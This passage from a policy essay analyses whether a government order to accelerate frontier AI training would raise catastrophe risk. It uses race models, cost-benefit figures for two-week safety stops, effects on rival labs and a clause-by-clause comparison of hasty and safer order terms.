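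Restraint by one company helps much less than a common rule. If one company slows to the common rule's pace while its rivals remain free to choose theirs, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. An order that forced this company to speed up again would return the chance to 75 per cent. An order that held every company to its racing pace would rule out the much safer common rule. But ordering a company to race changes nothing if it already intends to, much as the meatpacking order required little of Tyson that it didn't already intend to do.

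The figure of 7.5 per cent comes from an assumption rather than a measurement. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing on research, then chose how strongly the prize rewards speed to fit that assumption. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a racing company needs a monthly gain of only 1.7 per cent. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, no strength of reward fits the assumption. The model therefore gives a clear reason why rivals might go too fast, but only a rough idea of how much too fast.

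### What a two-week stop has to achieve

A quarter has 13 weeks, so a two-week stop uses about 15 per cent of its training time. To finish the same work by the end of the quarter, the developer would have to train 18 per cent faster for the other 11 weeks. One such stop a year uses less than 4 per cent of the year's training time.

The developer may recover part of the time lost to a stop. Suppose there is a one in four chance that a hidden fault will later force the developer to discard eight weeks of training. A stop certain to find the fault would save two weeks on average, which would make up for the time it took even without counting any harm to outsiders it prevented. If the stop had only an even chance of finding the fault, it would save one week on average.

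The rest of the benefit has to come from preventing harm. If a quarter's training is worth 1 billion dollars, two weeks of it are worth about 154 million. The stop is worth that price if it reduces the probability of an incident by enough:

| Harm an incident would cause | Fall in probability needed to justify the stop |
|---|---|
| 1 billion dollars | 15.4 percentage points |
| 10 billion dollars | 1.5 percentage points |
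| 100 billion dollars | 0.15 percentage points |

By this measure, a full stop is easy to justify after a serious alarm or when the possible harm is very large, but hard to justify for a vague worry about a moderate incident. A developer can lose less by stopping only its riskiest work, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly did in 2026, or by using the idle chips for safety research.

In Gan's first model, a two-week stop at the start of the 18-month scenario would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73.6 per cent, or to 72 per cent if the company used its research computing for safety work during the stop. If the chance started at 10 per cent, a two-week stop without that safety work would lower it by about 0.4 percentage points. Even that reduction would be worth far more than 154 million dollars if the catastrophe were a permanent loss of human control.

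The company would pay for the delay, though, while most of the benefit would go to other people. It may therefore refuse to stop when stopping would be worthwhile for society, even if no one has ordered it to continue.

### Whether an order could make training safer

An order could bring money for safety work. Government funds helped vaccine makers save time without skipping trials, and they could similarly pay for more reviewers, monitoring and spare sandboxes at an AI company. Officials could also help protect the company's models from theft.

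An order could also reduce rivalry. If the government merged three American companies into one programme, Gan's second model implies that the programme would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, because it would have no domestic rival to beat. But that benefit depends on the programme being free to choose its pace. If the government merged the companies to go faster, it would remove the pressure from domestic rivals but add its own pressure for speed.

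Compulsion could also drive away the people who do the safety work. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier company to imagine the government forcing Anthropic to remove a model's safety limits. In this scenario, employees work more slowly and formally, and senior alignment researchers leave first because they have strong convictions and enough money to quit. The government then gains control of the weakened company by rescuing it, but government rules and security clearances slow the work further.

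This is a thought experiment, and jhallard mainly worries about the company losing its lead. Slower work might make training safer if it left more time for checks. But officials might respond to slower progress with tighter deadlines, which the company would have to meet with fewer experienced safety researchers. It would have the same problem as a munitions works that expanded with newcomers, except that the British government could keep skilled munitions workers from leaving.

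### Whether stopping helps a less careful rival

A company that stops may let a more reckless one get ahead. How much this matters depends on how long it stops and how much more dangerous the rival is.

Suppose a careful developer has a 70 per cent chance of building a very powerful AI system first, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it does. Its rival has a 30 per cent chance of being first, and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it is. The total risk of disaster is 13 per cent (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20).

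If a two-week stop lowers the careful developer's chance of being first to 68 per cent, the developer only has to cut its own risk from 10 to 9.7 per cent to keep total risk the same. If a six-month stop lowers that chance to 40 per cent, it has to cut its own risk to 2.5 per cent. The objection is therefore much stronger against long stops by one company than against short ones.

Two weeks seems short compared with the American lead over foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that lead at four to eight months, so a two-week stop by every American company would use up 6 to 12 per cent of it. In Gan's second model, a company's chance of winning drops from 33.3 to 32.6 per cent if it falls two weeks behind two equal rivals. Delay may do more harm in real competition than in the model. According to jhallard, the top positions can change within weeks, and small leads tend to grow because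 better models bring in more users, money and data.

A developer that pauses training loses less if its rivals pause too. Fortune reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training during the summer of 2026, so neither benefited fully from the other's pause. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated, verifiable way to pace development, partly because monitoring becomes harder as models advance. Governments could help arrange this, although an American rule would not bind foreign developers.

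### A hypothetical order, clause by clause

If a government decided it urgently needed a new AI model and ordered a company to build it, a hasty order could remove most of the conditions that kept other accelerated programmes safe, though many of them could survive if the government drafted the order carefully.

| A hasty clause | A safer clause |
|---|---|
| Deliver the model within 180 days. | Add a day to the deadline for each day of a documented safety stop. |
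| Do not pause training without official permission. | Let staff on duty pause at once, and require an independent body to approve the restart. |
| Work around the clock. | Hire and train enough reviewers first, and limit their hours. |
| Receive payment on delivery. | Receive payment in advance for monitoring, spare sandboxes and the cost of stops. |
| Keep all incidents secret. | Report incidents to the independent body, and share the lessons with other developers. |
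| Have immunity for any harm caused by complying. | Have the government compensate the victims, with no immunity for anyone who ignores a serious alarm. |

A company might abuse the flexible deadline to excuse ordinary delays. The independent body could check the records after each stop and refuse extra days if the safety reason was false. The check should come after the stop because staff who have to justify a stop beforehand may act too late.

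The independent body would need experts who could understand the company's models. Barkett and colleagues point out that most of these experts work at AI companies, so the government would have to pay enough to attract them. Reviewers could have security clearances, so military secrecy need not prevent outside review. They should not work for the department that wants the model, or they would face the same deadline as the developer.

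The order should require the company to have its reviewers in place before it expands training. Otherwise the company might repeat the mistake of the vaccine maker Emergent, which had plenty of federal money but too few experienced staff.

No clause can provide a reliable test for dangerous behaviour that researchers do not yet know how to detect. The order could follow Barkett and colleagues' recommendation and let a model move to the next stage only when there is positive evidence that it is safe. Work might then stop for months if nobody could produce that evidence. If the government overruled the independent body whenever that happened, the power to stop work would protect people only from problems that were quick to fix.
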